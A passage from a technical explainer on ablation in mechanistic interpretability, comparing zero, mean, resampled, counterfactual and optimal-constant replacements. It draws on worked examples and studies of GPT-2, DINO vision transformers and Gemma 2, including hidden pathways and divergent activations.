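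The experiment is convincing evidence that constants cannot make an arbitrary part of the network perform the task, but it is weaker evidence about the circuits the search selects. The search tunes the constants and the connections together, so it favours connections that happen to work well with a helpful constant.

Like a mean over prompts that share an answer, a fitted constant can supply information about the task as a whole. Suppose that 80 percent of the answers are "Paris" and the rest are "Rome", that the intact model is always certain of the right one, and that only the ablated head carries the answer. If the constant makes the model split its probability evenly between the two answers, the average loss is 0.69. If it makes the model give "Paris" a probability of 80 percent, the loss falls to 0.50. The ablation is still total, but the loss is lower because the constant reflects the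 mix of prompts.

### How the constant depends on the experiment

Unlike zero, an optimal constant depends on the task. If a head has a Δ_opt of 0.01 on one task and 0.05 on another, the two figures generally come from different replacement values. They can be compared as answers to Li and Janson's question, but not as effects of the same intervention.

The best constant also depends on the loss. In the worked example, √12 is best for squared error. For the absolute difference between outputs, the best constant is 2, which matches the more common output exactly and gives an average loss of 8, compared with 12 for √12.

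The optimal constant for a component also depends on what else the researcher ablates. Suppose components A and B each output 1 or −1, independently and equally often, and the network outputs (A + B)², which is 4 or 0. If we ablate only A, the best constant is 0 and the loss (expected squared error) is 5. The same is true of B. If we ablate both and reuse these constants, the output is always 0 and the loss is 8. If we instead fit the two constants together, any pair that adds up to √2 is optimal. The output is then always 2 and the loss is 4.

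Constants fitted one component at a time can therefore be poor choices for a whole circuit. Each new circuit needs its own training, though some searches train the constants while choosing the circuit. In the same example, ablating both components does less damage than ablating either one alone. Li and Janson note that, under every ablation method they consider, removing more of a network can fail to increase the loss. So even the optimal loss gap does not divide a model's performance into shares for each component. They also say that they have no entirely precise definition of importance, and that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure of it is the correct one.

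## How far each replacement takes the network from its normal activations

A common objection to ablation is that it takes the network off-distribution, which can mean three things. The component may rarely or never produce the inserted value. The value may be ordinary but conflict with the other activations in the same run. Or the later layers may respond to it in a way they never do on ordinary inputs.

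Suppose the two heads from the earlier case, which always send the same signal, output either 1 or −1. Resampling only one of them inserts an ordinary value but can make the two outputs differ. A later neuron that computes max(0, a − b − 1), where a and b are the heads' outputs, is normally inactive because a equals b, but it becomes active when a is 1 and b is −1. If every neuron in the next layer takes input from only one of the heads, each still gets an ordinary input, and the mismatch has no effect in that layer.

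Mean ablation can have the opposite result. It replaces a with its average, 0, which the head never produces, but the neuron that compares the heads stays inactive whether b is 1 or −1.

### Is the value typical? A Gaussian calculation

An idealised calculation shows how the baselines differ. Suppose that a head's activation is a vector of d = 64 numbers that follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Real activations are not Gaussian, so the results are only a guide. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a vector a from the centre is

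D²(a) = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

This measures the deviation in each direction relative to how much the head normally varies in that direction. If the 64 numbers are independent, D² is the sum of their squared deviations, each in units of that number's standard deviation. Each squared deviation averages 1, so normal activations have an average D² of 64, and about 95 percent of them have a D² between 44 and 88.

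If we replace an activation A with a constant c, the expected squared distance between them is 64 + D²(c), because A − c is the sum of A − μ and μ − c, and the cross term averages to zero. If we replace it with a resampled value, the expected squared distance is 128, because the difference between two independent activations has covariance 2Σ.

| Replacement | Squared distance from the centre | Expected squared distance from the true activation |
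|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 64 |
| Resampled value | 64 on average | 128 |
| Zero | μᵀΣ⁻¹μ | 64 + μᵀΣ⁻¹μ |
| Any other constant c | D²(c) | 64 + D²(c) |

The mean has the smallest expected squared distance from the true activation of any constant, but it is closer to the center of the distribution than almost any activation the head produces. A resampled value is typical of the head's activations, but its expected squared distance from the true activation is twice that of the mean. Zero can be anywhere from the exact center of the distribution to extremely far from it, depending on the mean activation μ.

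The total distance can be misleading, because the direction also matters. Suppose the 64 numbers are independent and each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Then μᵀΣ⁻¹μ is 64, so zero is as far from the centre as a typical activation. But if a later neuron adds up the 64 numbers, its total normally has a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of 8. Zero ablation makes that total 0, which is eight standard deviations below the mean.

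Mean ablation has the reverse problem. Every weighted sum of the numbers takes its average value, so a neuron that reads only one such sum gets an ordinary input. But a computation that depends on how far the numbers are from their averages gets an abnormal input, because their squared deviations add up to 0 instead of about 64. The mean is also not necessarily neutral. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares this to averaging the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible", which does not give "mediocre".

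Measurements in real models fit the role of μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation of the units most involved in judging grammar. In five of the model families, including Llama and Mistral, average activations were close to zero, and the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages often differed significantly from zero, the correlation was 0.541. This evidence is suggestive because the formula depends on the size of the mean relative to the spread, while the paper reports the means in absolute terms.

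An optimal constant need not be close to the component's normal activations. Li and Janson start the search at the mean but do not penalise the constant for moving away from normal activations. No one appears to have published a measurement of how far trained constants end up from them. In the earlier example where the constant (−1, 5) opened an unused route, the second number was always 0 in normal operation, so normal variation cannot account for the 5.

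### Cosine similarity as a measure

Researchers often use simpler measures of distance, such as the cosine of the angle between the original and the changed activation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used this measure to check the effects of adding a vector, patching and adding noise in Gemma 3. The cosine similarity was always above 0.99, and the changed activation was between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long as the original. For pairs of unmodified activations at the same position, the middle 90 percent of cosine similarities were between 0.997 and 1.000, and the middle 90 percent of length ratios were between 0.90 and 1.11.

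The paper concludes that the changed activations were well within the natural range. Their lengths support this, but the first figure does not rule out a cosine of 0.992, which would be outside that range.

Cosine similarity is also insensitive when activations have a large constant part. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, although they differ in the sign of the second number, which carries all the information. Subtracting the mean first gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1.

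The paper's stronger argument is that interventions at several token positions shifted activations by similar amounts, but only those at one position affected the model's confidence. If unusual activations were simply disrupting the network, interventions at the other positions would probably have affected confidence too, unless later layers use little information from those positions.

### Almost any replacement is inconsistent

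Even a replacement value that is typical for the component is usually inconsistent with the rest of the network's activations. Li and Janson argue that a network's activations nearly determine one another, so changing almost any one of them produces a combination with a probability density close to zero. Nearly every internal intervention is off-distribution in this sense, whichever baseline is used.

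A small Gaussian example shows how quickly the conflict grows. Let A be the number we replace and B a number from another component, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be their correlation. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the pair (A, B) normally averages 2. After replacement it averages

1/(1 − ρ²) for the mean, and 2/(1 − ρ²) for a resampled value.

With ρ = 0.99, the pair's squared distance from the centre is about 101 with a random donor and about 50 with the mean, which is still about 25 times the normal value. As ρ approaches 1, both distances grow without limit.

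The standard remedy for this in work on input features is to draw a missing pixel from the values that are plausible given the surrounding pixels. This doesn't help much here, because B almost determines A. In the example, plausible values of A have a standard deviation of only 0.14 around the value that B predicts, so drawing from them would restore most of the information the ablation was supposed to remove.

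Using the same donor prompt for every component avoids the conflict, but then the network is just running on that prompt. Some inconsistency is unavoidable when an ablation removes one component's information while the others keep processing the real input.

Li and Janson conclude that checking whether a replacement gives later layers wrong information is more useful than checking whether it keeps activations normal. Their criterion is more lenient in that it allows an unusual value if later layers respond to it as they would to the original, but stricter in that an ordinary value from the wrong input can fail, even when nothing else in the network conflicts with it.

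Still, the amount of conflict seems to matter. Li and Janson observe that resample ablation does relatively little damage when they test circuits on a year-completion task, where all the prompts share one template. It does much more on IOI, where the donor's wording can differ at nearly every position, and they attribute the greater damage to the inconsistent information that such donors insert.

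The table compares the baselines on all three questions.

| Replacement | Is the value typical? | Does it fit the other activations? | Do later layers behave normally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Only if the component often outputs values near zero | No, and the component's constant part is also missing | Often not, if they rely on that constant |
| Mean | Central, but possibly unlike any real output | Conflicts with the details of the current input | Yes if they respond linearly, but thresholds can cause trouble |
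| Resampled value | Yes | Usually conflicts in many details | They may process the wrong input or react to the conflict |
| Counterfactual value | Yes | Conflicts mainly in the detail that differs | More often, but the donor's detail can mislead them |
| Matched Gaussian | Typical in average and spread, otherwise possibly not | Conflicts with the current input | They may react to impossible combinations |
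| Optimal constant | Not necessarily | Fits only as far as this lowers the loss | The final output stays as close as possible, but the layers before it may not |

No baseline guarantees normal behaviour in later layers, because this also depends on the network's weights. It has to be measured.

### Registers in vision transformers

*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) shows how much these differences can matter in image models. The models it studies divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a token. An additional token, CLS, summarises the whole image. Some DINO models also have four register tokens, which do not correspond to any part of the image. They give the network somewhere to store global information that it would otherwise write into the patch tokens.

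Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers' activations after every transformer block in DINOv2 with registers and in DINOv3. They compared four replacements:

- a vector of zeros;
- the average for that layer over 5,000 images;
- Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance for each number;
- the registers of other images in the batch, shuffled separately at each layer.

They then tested the models' output on three tasks. For classification, a linear classifier sorted images into 1,000 categories. For correspondence, they matched patches between pairs of images. For segmentation, a linear classifier labelled every patch, and the score measured how well the labelled areas overlapped the correct ones. The last two rows of the table give the cosine similarity between the patch vectors with and without the replacement.

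| Measure and model | Registers unchanged | Zero | Mean | Matched noise | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (%), DINOv2 | 67.3 | 48.4 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 67.8 |
| Classification (%), DINOv3 | 62.0 | 25.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Correspondence (%), DINOv2 | 69.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| Correspondence (%), DINOv3 | 78.9 | 57.8 | 78.8 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Segmentation (%), DINOv2 | 71.3 | 61.7 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 71.2 |
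| Segmentation (%), DINOv3 | 78.5 | 47.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| Patch similarity, DINOv2 | 1.000 | 0.605 | 0.959 | 0.955 | 0.952 |
| Patch similarity, DINOv3 | 1.000 | 0.584 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Zeroing the registers cut DINOv3's classification accuracy by 36.6 percentage points, while the other replacements left it at about 62 percent. The same pattern appeared in models about four times as large. In the larger DINOv3, zeroing reduced accuracy from 73.3 to 36.8 percent, but each of the other replacements gave 73.4 percent.

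The attention patterns also changed far more with zeros than with averages. Parodi and colleagues measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that ranges from 0 for identical patterns to log 2, or about 0.69. At the last layer, the divergence was 0.177 with zeros and 0.001 with averages in DINOv3, and 0.144 and 0.005 in DINOv2. The divergence started at 0 in the first layer and grew through the network, which suggests that the disturbance from the zeros spread from layer to layer.

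The three harmless replacements have little in common except that they preserve the registers' average activation. Most likely, the models rely on this constant part but hardly need image-specific information from the registers for these tasks. Shuffling is especially informative because performance stays the same even though the registers at different layers come from different images, a combination of real values that doesn't normally occur.

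Zeroing four randomly chosen patch tokens lowered the small models' classification accuracy by at most about one point, so the registers are unusually sensitive to zeroing.

As another control, Parodi and colleagues replaced the CLS token with its mean. Classification accuracy fell to 0.1 percent, the same as with zeros and no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. So a typical value does not preserve performance when the token carries information the task needs. This result was almost guaranteed, though, because the classifier uses the CLS token after the last block, and any constant there gives it the same input for every image.

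The experiment replaced the registers at every layer and kept the models' weights fixed, so it does not rule out that a single layer needs the registers' content, or that a model would need it after further training. Parodi and colleagues also conclude from zeroing CLS that registers protect the patches from depending on it. Zeroing CLS lowered the segmentation score from 70.8 to 33.7 percent in DINOv2 without registers, but by less than one point in the models with registers. Some of the 37-point loss could come from removing the CLS token's constant part, just as removing the registers' constant part caused a loss when they were zeroed.

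### Harmless and harmful divergence

The register experiment shows that only some shifts disturb later layers. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) try to identify which shifts do. They call an activation divergent if it lies outside the range the network naturally produces for the intended class of input.

Mixing values from real activations can produce an activation that diverges from the normal ones. Suppose that the normal values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but taking one number from each can give (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that a convex region always contains such mixtures only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also found divergence in Llama-based language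 models with three common methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping trained subspaces between inputs.

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it does not affect the result of later computation. For example, if the next layer depends only on the sum of two numbers, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other does not change the layer's output. In general, a change v is harmless to a later computation f if f(h + v) = f(h) for all the relevant activations h. Such a change may still mislead a researcher who wants to explain the steps inside f, because those steps can change even when the result does not.

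Harmful divergence can activate hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. In one of their examples, an activation of four numbers feeds three neurons:

n₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

n₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

n₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network answers "A" if the sum of the neurons is positive and "B" otherwise. The natural activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third neuron is inactive on all four.

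Suppose a researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The activation (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers "A" as expected. But n₁ and n₂ are 0, so the answer comes entirely from n₃. The experiment appears to confirm the researcher's explanation, although the network never produces "A" this way without the intervention.

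Zero ablation can activate the same pathway. The number h₃ is always 1, so it carries no information, and mean ablation leaves it unchanged. Setting it to 0 makes n₃ equal to 1 on both A inputs, which raises their scores from 0.25 and 0.5 to 1.25 and 1.5. The B scores stay at 0. Accuracy is still perfect, but most of the score for A now comes from a neuron that is normally inactive.

A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, whose score depends on n₃ and on a number supplied by the context. The network switches to C when this number exceeds 0.75 after the intervention, compared with 1.25 without it. Tests in contexts where the number is below 0.75 would miss the change. Similarly, a small ablation loss gap on one task does not show that the ablated network would behave normally elsewhere.

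As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the intervention with the counterfactual latent loss, which penalizes differences between the changed activation and a target. The target is an average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the intervention's success rate. In a synthetic task, a version that applies only to the relevant directions reduced divergence along them from 0.032 to 0.007, and the trained intervention also transferred better to inputs outside its training set.

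A similar penalty could keep an optimal constant near normal activations. The natural target would be the overall mean, because the constant is not supposed to represent any particular input. The penalty would then move the constant closer to the mean but raise the loss, so the constant would no longer be optimal. Grant and colleagues also caution that smaller divergence does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and that their loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence.

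### Looking for hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from normal activations can identify harmful divergence. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' normal answers. After an intervention succeeded, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to determine whether its success depended on them.

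Liu and Chen scored each distance measure by how often it ranks an intervention that succeeds through a hidden pathway as farther from normal than one that succeeds genuinely, where 0.5 is chance. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", two measures of distance from nearby natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the interventions that relied on hidden pathways were usually closer to normal activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change to the activations can switch the answer through a hidden pathway, while switching it genuinely often requires a larger change.

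An alternative test examines the layers after the intervention. It reruns the network while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. If much of the preference for that answer disappears, the answer depended on abnormal activity. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the scores in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Comparing the later activations with natural combinations helped in some cases, but no version of the test was reliable in all of them.

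Trained interventions were especially likely to use hidden pathways. Liu and Chen used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in activation space and swaps activations along it between prompts. When the added pathways pushed neurons outside their normal ranges, 81 to 100 percent of the method's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2 small, a training penalty on unusual later activations reduced the share of successes that relied on them from nearly all to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent.

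Gradient descent also finds optimal constants, which is a reason to check them for the same problem. The evidence is indirect, because Liu and Chen trained interventions to change the model's answer, whereas optimal ablation uses a fixed value to preserve it. Their penalty would still be a more direct safeguard than keeping the constant close to the mean, because it applies to the later layers' behaviour.

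Hidden pathways seem to matter less in unmodified models, where at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. The main exception came when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B. About 30 percent of the successes on a verb agreement task then showed signs of a hidden pathway. The test can also miss many hidden pathways. It examines only MLP neurons at the last token, and it detected at most 2.6 percent of the cases in which an added pathway used unusual combinations of ordinary neuron values.

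## How the choice changes the measured importance of a component

Changing the replacement value can change the measured importance of components by raising or lowering all the loss gaps by a similar factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged, or by reordering the components. To look for both effects on IOI, Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small in six ways and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

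| Replacement | Average Δ | Δ_opt as a share of this Δ (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled value | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean over task prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual value | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

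To get the third column, Li and Janson divided each component's gap under the optimal constant by its gap under the other replacement, then took the median. For the median component, the gap is about nine times as large with zeroing as with the optimal constant, 5.6 times as large with resampling, and three times as large with the task mean. The optimal constant necessarily gives the smallest gap of any total ablation, so only the size of the difference is informative.

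For the median component, the counterfactual ablation gap is close to the optimal one, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap. Half of the components have a counterfactual gap no more than 1.125 times their optimal gap. Together they contribute at most 0.0039 to the average counterfactual gap of 0.0296, so the other half contribute at least 86 percent of it. The choice between the two methods therefore matters a great deal for some components, though it hardly matters for many others. Li and Janson give only summary figures, which don't identify the heads or MLP blocks where the choice matters a great deal.

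Some of the damage from means and resampled values may come from how Li and Janson handled prompts of different lengths. The mean they insert at the last token mostly reflects what the component does at other tokens. The optimal constant is also shared across the late positions, but training can adapt it to the last token, where they measure the loss.

Resampling has a similar problem when the donor is longer than the prompt, because Li and Janson align their first tokens. They first tried using the donor's last tokens, so the misalignment may not explain much of the gap. Counterfactual ablation avoids the problem.

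### A change of scale or a change of order

Suppose three heads have loss gaps of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 under optimal ablation. If zeroing multiplies every gap by nine, the gaps become 0.09, 0.18 and 0.36, and the third head is still the most important. But suppose zeroing instead adds damage from the heads' constant parts: 0.30 for the first head, zero for the second and 0.05 for the third. The gaps are then 0.31, 0.02 and 0.09, so the least important head now ranks first.

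A change of scale doesn't alter the ranking of the heads, but it can alter which ones pass a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.03, only the third head counts as important under the optimal constant, but all three do when zeroing multiplies the gaps by nine. The change of scale also makes gaps from studies with different baselines hard to compare.

The rank correlations in the table measure the change of order. If they are Spearman coefficients, the usual kind, then

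ρ = 1 − 6 · (the sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a component's two ranks and n is 156. We can turn this around to find the typical difference in rank, as the square root of the average d². Compared with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, a component is typically about 41 places away under zero ablation, 27 under mean ablation, 26 under resample ablation and 19 under the optimal constant. Two unrelated rankings would typically differ by 64 places.

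Zeroing changes the order much more than the other methods. Mean and resample ablation are about equally close to the counterfactual order, although resampling gives noticeably larger gaps. Correlations with the counterfactual gaps on a log scale, which reflect size as well as order, show a similar pattern: 0.626 for zero, 0.831 for the mean, 0.826 for resampling and 0.908 for the optimal constant.

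### Is counterfactual ablation a fair yardstick?

Li and Janson compare the other methods with counterfactual ablation because they think it was the best earlier way to isolate deletion. They also argue that the optimal constant may measure deletion more accurately. If they are right, a correlation of 1 with counterfactual ablation is the wrong target, because a perfect measure would disagree with counterfactual ablation wherever counterfactual ablation is wrong.

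The comparison is still informative because optimal ablation has so little in common with counterfactual ablation. Resample ablation, like counterfactual ablation, inserts real activations, and counterfactual means come from the same kind of prompts as counterfactual activations, so shared side effects could raise both methods' correlations with counterfactual ablation. Optimal ablation has neither similarity, yet its correlation is the highest.

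Some disagreement between methods is also legitimate. A constant removes information about the template, while a matched donor preserves it, so a head that carries only this information can have a large gap under a constant and none under a matched donor.

A rank correlation also gives every position the same weight, although researchers usually care most about the top of the list. Moving a component from 120th to 140th place lowers the coefficient as much as moving one from 1st to 21st. Two rankings with a correlation of 0.907 can therefore disagree considerably about the ten most important components, while two with a correlation of 0.590 can agree completely about them. The comparison also covers only one task in one small model.

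### Tracing where a model recalls facts

The replacement can affect a component's measured importance even when the researcher applies it elsewhere in the network. One example is causal tracing, a method from 2022 for finding the components that help a model recall a fact. A typical prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", with the answer "Paris". The researcher corrupts the embeddings of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", to make the model less likely to answer correctly. The researcher then runs the model on the corrupted prompt again with one component's output restored to its original value. If this restores the correct answer, the component probably carries information about the subject that the model needs.

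Let p be the probability of the right answer for the intact prompt, p_c for the corrupted prompt, and p_r for the corrupted prompt with the component restored. The effect of the component is

1 − (the average of max(0, p − p_r)) / (the average of p − the average of p_c).

The score is 1 if restoring the component always fully recovers the answer. Li and Janson set it to 0 if the formula gives a negative number.

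The original method corrupts the subject by adding Gaussian noise to each number in its embedding, with three times that number's usual standard deviation. Each corrupted number still has a correlation of about 0.32 with the original, and an embedding in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers. If these numbers vary independently, the corrupted embedding still contains more than enough information to identify the token, although the model may not be able to extract it.

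Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise to them. They trained the constant on 60 percent of a set of factual prompts and tested both methods in GPT-2 XL on the rest. The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6 percent. Noise reduced this to 12.3 percent, and the constant to 8.7 percent. The constant could reduce it further because noise is only a partial ablation.

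The measured importance of the attention layers depended on whether the constant or noise was used. At the last token, restoring five consecutive attention layers had a peak effect of 42.6 percent with the constant, for layers 30 to 34, and 20.2 percent with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average effect was 1.7 percent with the constant and 7.0 percent with noise. The constant therefore made the late layers look more important and the middle layers less important, so the two sets of results differ by more than a scale factor.

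Noise gave such small effects for single layers that the original study concentrated on windows of several layers. With the constant, attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each had an effect above 8 percent on their own, much more than the other layers. The results also differed at the subject's own tokens, where windows of nine attention layers had slightly positive effects from layer 0 to layer 30 under noise, but large effects only in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30 with the constant.

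Li and Janson conclude that the constant locates the relevant components more precisely. Some of the higher peak results from training, because they train the constant to bring the probability with the component restored as close as possible to the intact model's. Training cannot explain the lower effects in the middle layers, since it would tend to raise those too. Still, the sharper contrast may not be more accurate. Nobody has an independent record of where GPT-2 XL retrieves these facts, and the model could actually use many layers to do so.

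### One feature in Gemma 2

The gaps so far measure changes in a model's predictions. Researchers also use ablation to find out which head drives a feature inside the network. In an informal blog post about Google's Gemma-2-2B, zero and mean ablation gave opposite answers. The author trained a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features on the residual stream after layer 12. One feature was active on the second occurrence of a recently seen word or phrase. To find its source, the author ablated heads in layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences, each containing tokens A and B, a short gap, and then A again.

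| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature with zeros | Change with averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

Replacing each head's output with zeros made head 3 appear to be the feature's main source. When averages were used instead, replacing a head never reduced the feature, and the largest effect came from head 2, which had no effect under zeroing.

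The post attributes the disagreement to the network's unpredictable reaction to zeros, which its heads never output in training. A simpler mechanism, in which no part of the network reacts abnormally, would also be enough to explain it. Suppose the feature has an average activation of 10 and head 3 contributes about 6 of this on every sequence. Zeroing the head removes the 6, while replacing its output with its average keeps the 6.

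The 6 could be an offset that head 3 adds to any text, in which case the head has little to do with repetition. But every test sequence contained a repeated token, so the head's average at the final token could keep the repetition signal, as an average over IOI prompts does. An average over all token positions would dilute that signal. Averaging over similar sequences without a repeat would help distinguish these explanations. The post's conclusion that the apparent circuit disappears under mean ablation is stronger than the comparison supports.

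The evidence also comes from only one layer of one model, and the effect sizes come from a single run, although the qualitative result held for autoencoders trained from two more random starting points. The author did not test resampling.

### Looking for backup heads

A backup name mover can look unimportant because it does little until the main name movers are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tests whether ablation with different replacements can find the eight backups that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small. In its experiments, zeroing the three main name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Zeroing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

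A better baseline cannot help if a backup is completely dormant. Suppose that the lead of the right name is

q + (1 − q) · b,

where q is 1 while the main name movers work and 0 when they have been removed, and b is the backup's output. While q is 1, b is multiplied by zero, so no replacement for it has any effect. Once q is 0, the lead depends entirely on b.

The paper therefore measures each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main name movers removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. The effect is the squared change in the logits, centred and weighted by the intact model's probabilities. For small changes, this is about twice the KL divergence.

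The table shows how well this joint ranking finds the backups, compared with an ordinary ranking based on ablating one head at a time in the intact model. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133 candidates, so 0.5 is chance.

| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Resampled value | Matched Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
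| Joint ranking | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The choice of baseline changes the single-ablation score by 0.15, which is large on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1. But even the worst joint-ablation score is far above the best single-ablation score, so for this problem, which heads to remove together matters more than what to put in their place.

The joint ranking is probably less sensitive to the baseline because it compares each head's effect with and without the name movers. Zeroing a head may have a large effect only because later layers depend on the head's constant part. If that effect is the same in both states, it cancels and the head does not rise in the ranking. The cancellation is less complete for a head whose effect grows when the name movers are removed, because the measure squares the changes. If a head's effect on the logits grows from 0 to 2, its score is 2² − 0² = 4, but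 if a constant disturbance adds 3 in both states, the score is 5² − 3² = 16.

Unlike the usual versions, the two random replacements are in effect random constants. For resampling, the paper draws one activation for each head from a random prompt and token position, and uses it for every prompt and in both states. The Gaussian value is also drawn once for each head. Keeping the donor fixed prevents a change of donor from being mistaken for a change in the head's effect, but it also means the table has no results for resampling with a new donor for each prompt.

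Mean ablation does best in both rows, possibly because Wang and colleagues labeled heads as backups after replacing the name movers' outputs with averages. Mean ablation also uses averages, so it may be more likely to recover the same heads. It also keeps the constant parts of the output that have nothing to do with copying names, which would explain why it improves single ablation the most.

In a further check with zeros, the researchers took 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage from removing them. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the score fell to 0.40, so general damage to the model does not reveal the backups. In a second check, also with zeros, they kept the normalisation factors at their intact values, and the score rose from 0.941 to 0.983. This suggests that the rescaling described earlier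 makes some heads look like backups when they are not.

Even in the joint ranking, only four of the eight backup heads were in the top eight with zero ablation. A ranking can score high over 141 candidates despite many errors at the top, which is also a reason for caution about the rank correlations on IOI.

### When the choice matters less

Some findings do not depend much on the replacement. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) tested whether language models given examples of "off-by-one addition", such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", would continue the pattern. With 16 examples, the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 did so 86 percent of the time. When they replaced the outputs of six heads with those from a matching prompt in which the sums were ordinary, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six randomly chosen heads had little effect.

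This is counterfactual ablation, and the donor carries a specific instruction to add nothing to the sum. That would normally be a source of spoofing. Here it makes little difference to the conclusion, because a model that received no information from these heads would probably fall back on ordinary addition too.

Mean ablation would depend more on the reference set, because an average over off-by-one prompts could preserve the added 1 that all of those prompts require.

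Ye and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on removing anything. They took the outputs of nine heads, the six plus three with weaker effects, and added them to the residual stream on prompts such as "2=2" followed by "3=". Together, these outputs favoured the next number up. Individual heads contributed in different ways. For example, one promoted the number after the input, and another suppressed the input itself.

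A broader check comes from Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, who varied how often the symbols B and C appeared in a long prompt. They measured how the counts changed the preference of Pythia-410M, a small language model, between two answer words. They then selected small sets of heads and tested them with eight replacement methods. The removal score is

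1 − |the effect of the counts after ablation| / |the effect before|,

so 1 means that the ablation removes the whole effect. Across the eight methods, the lowest score was 0.81 when all the Bs came first, 0.52 when all the Cs came first, 0.80 when the symbols alternated, and 0.71 when their order was random. For comparison, zeroing random heads from the same layers gave scores of only 0.02 to 0.07 in a separate set of experiments.

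Every method found a substantial effect, but in all four orders at least one replacement fell short of 0.85, the researchers' minimum removal score for a successful set. The selection procedure also makes agreement between methods more likely, because Li and colleagues chose heads that did well on two tests, one that zeroed their outputs and one that inserted averages from prompts with the opposite counts. Heads on which these tests disagreed were less likely to be chosen.

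The removal score is also less sensitive than the loss gap to a head's constant part, because it compares two conditions. Suppose a head adds 6 to the preference for one word when there are many Bs and 4 when there are few, so it contributes 2 to the difference between the conditions. Zeroing the head lowers the preference by 6 in the first condition and 4 in the second, while inserting its average, 5, lowers it by 1 in the first and raises it by 1 in the second. If nothing else in the network reacts, both methods remove the same effect of 2. The KL divergence on individual prompts would be very different for the two methods, because zeroing shifts the preference by about 5 each time and inserting the average shifts it by only 1.

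Zeros and averages give similar results when the head's constant part is small, as in the language models whose average activations were close to zero, or when the measure cancels it. They give different results when later layers depend on the constant part and the measure captures the damage, as with the registers in the DINO image models. In the Gemma 2 post, head 3's effect on the first feature depended on the baseline, but ablating head 6 reduced a different feature, active in repeated phrasing, by about 30 percent with both zeros and averages. Removing head 6's constant part as well therefore made almost no difference to that feature.

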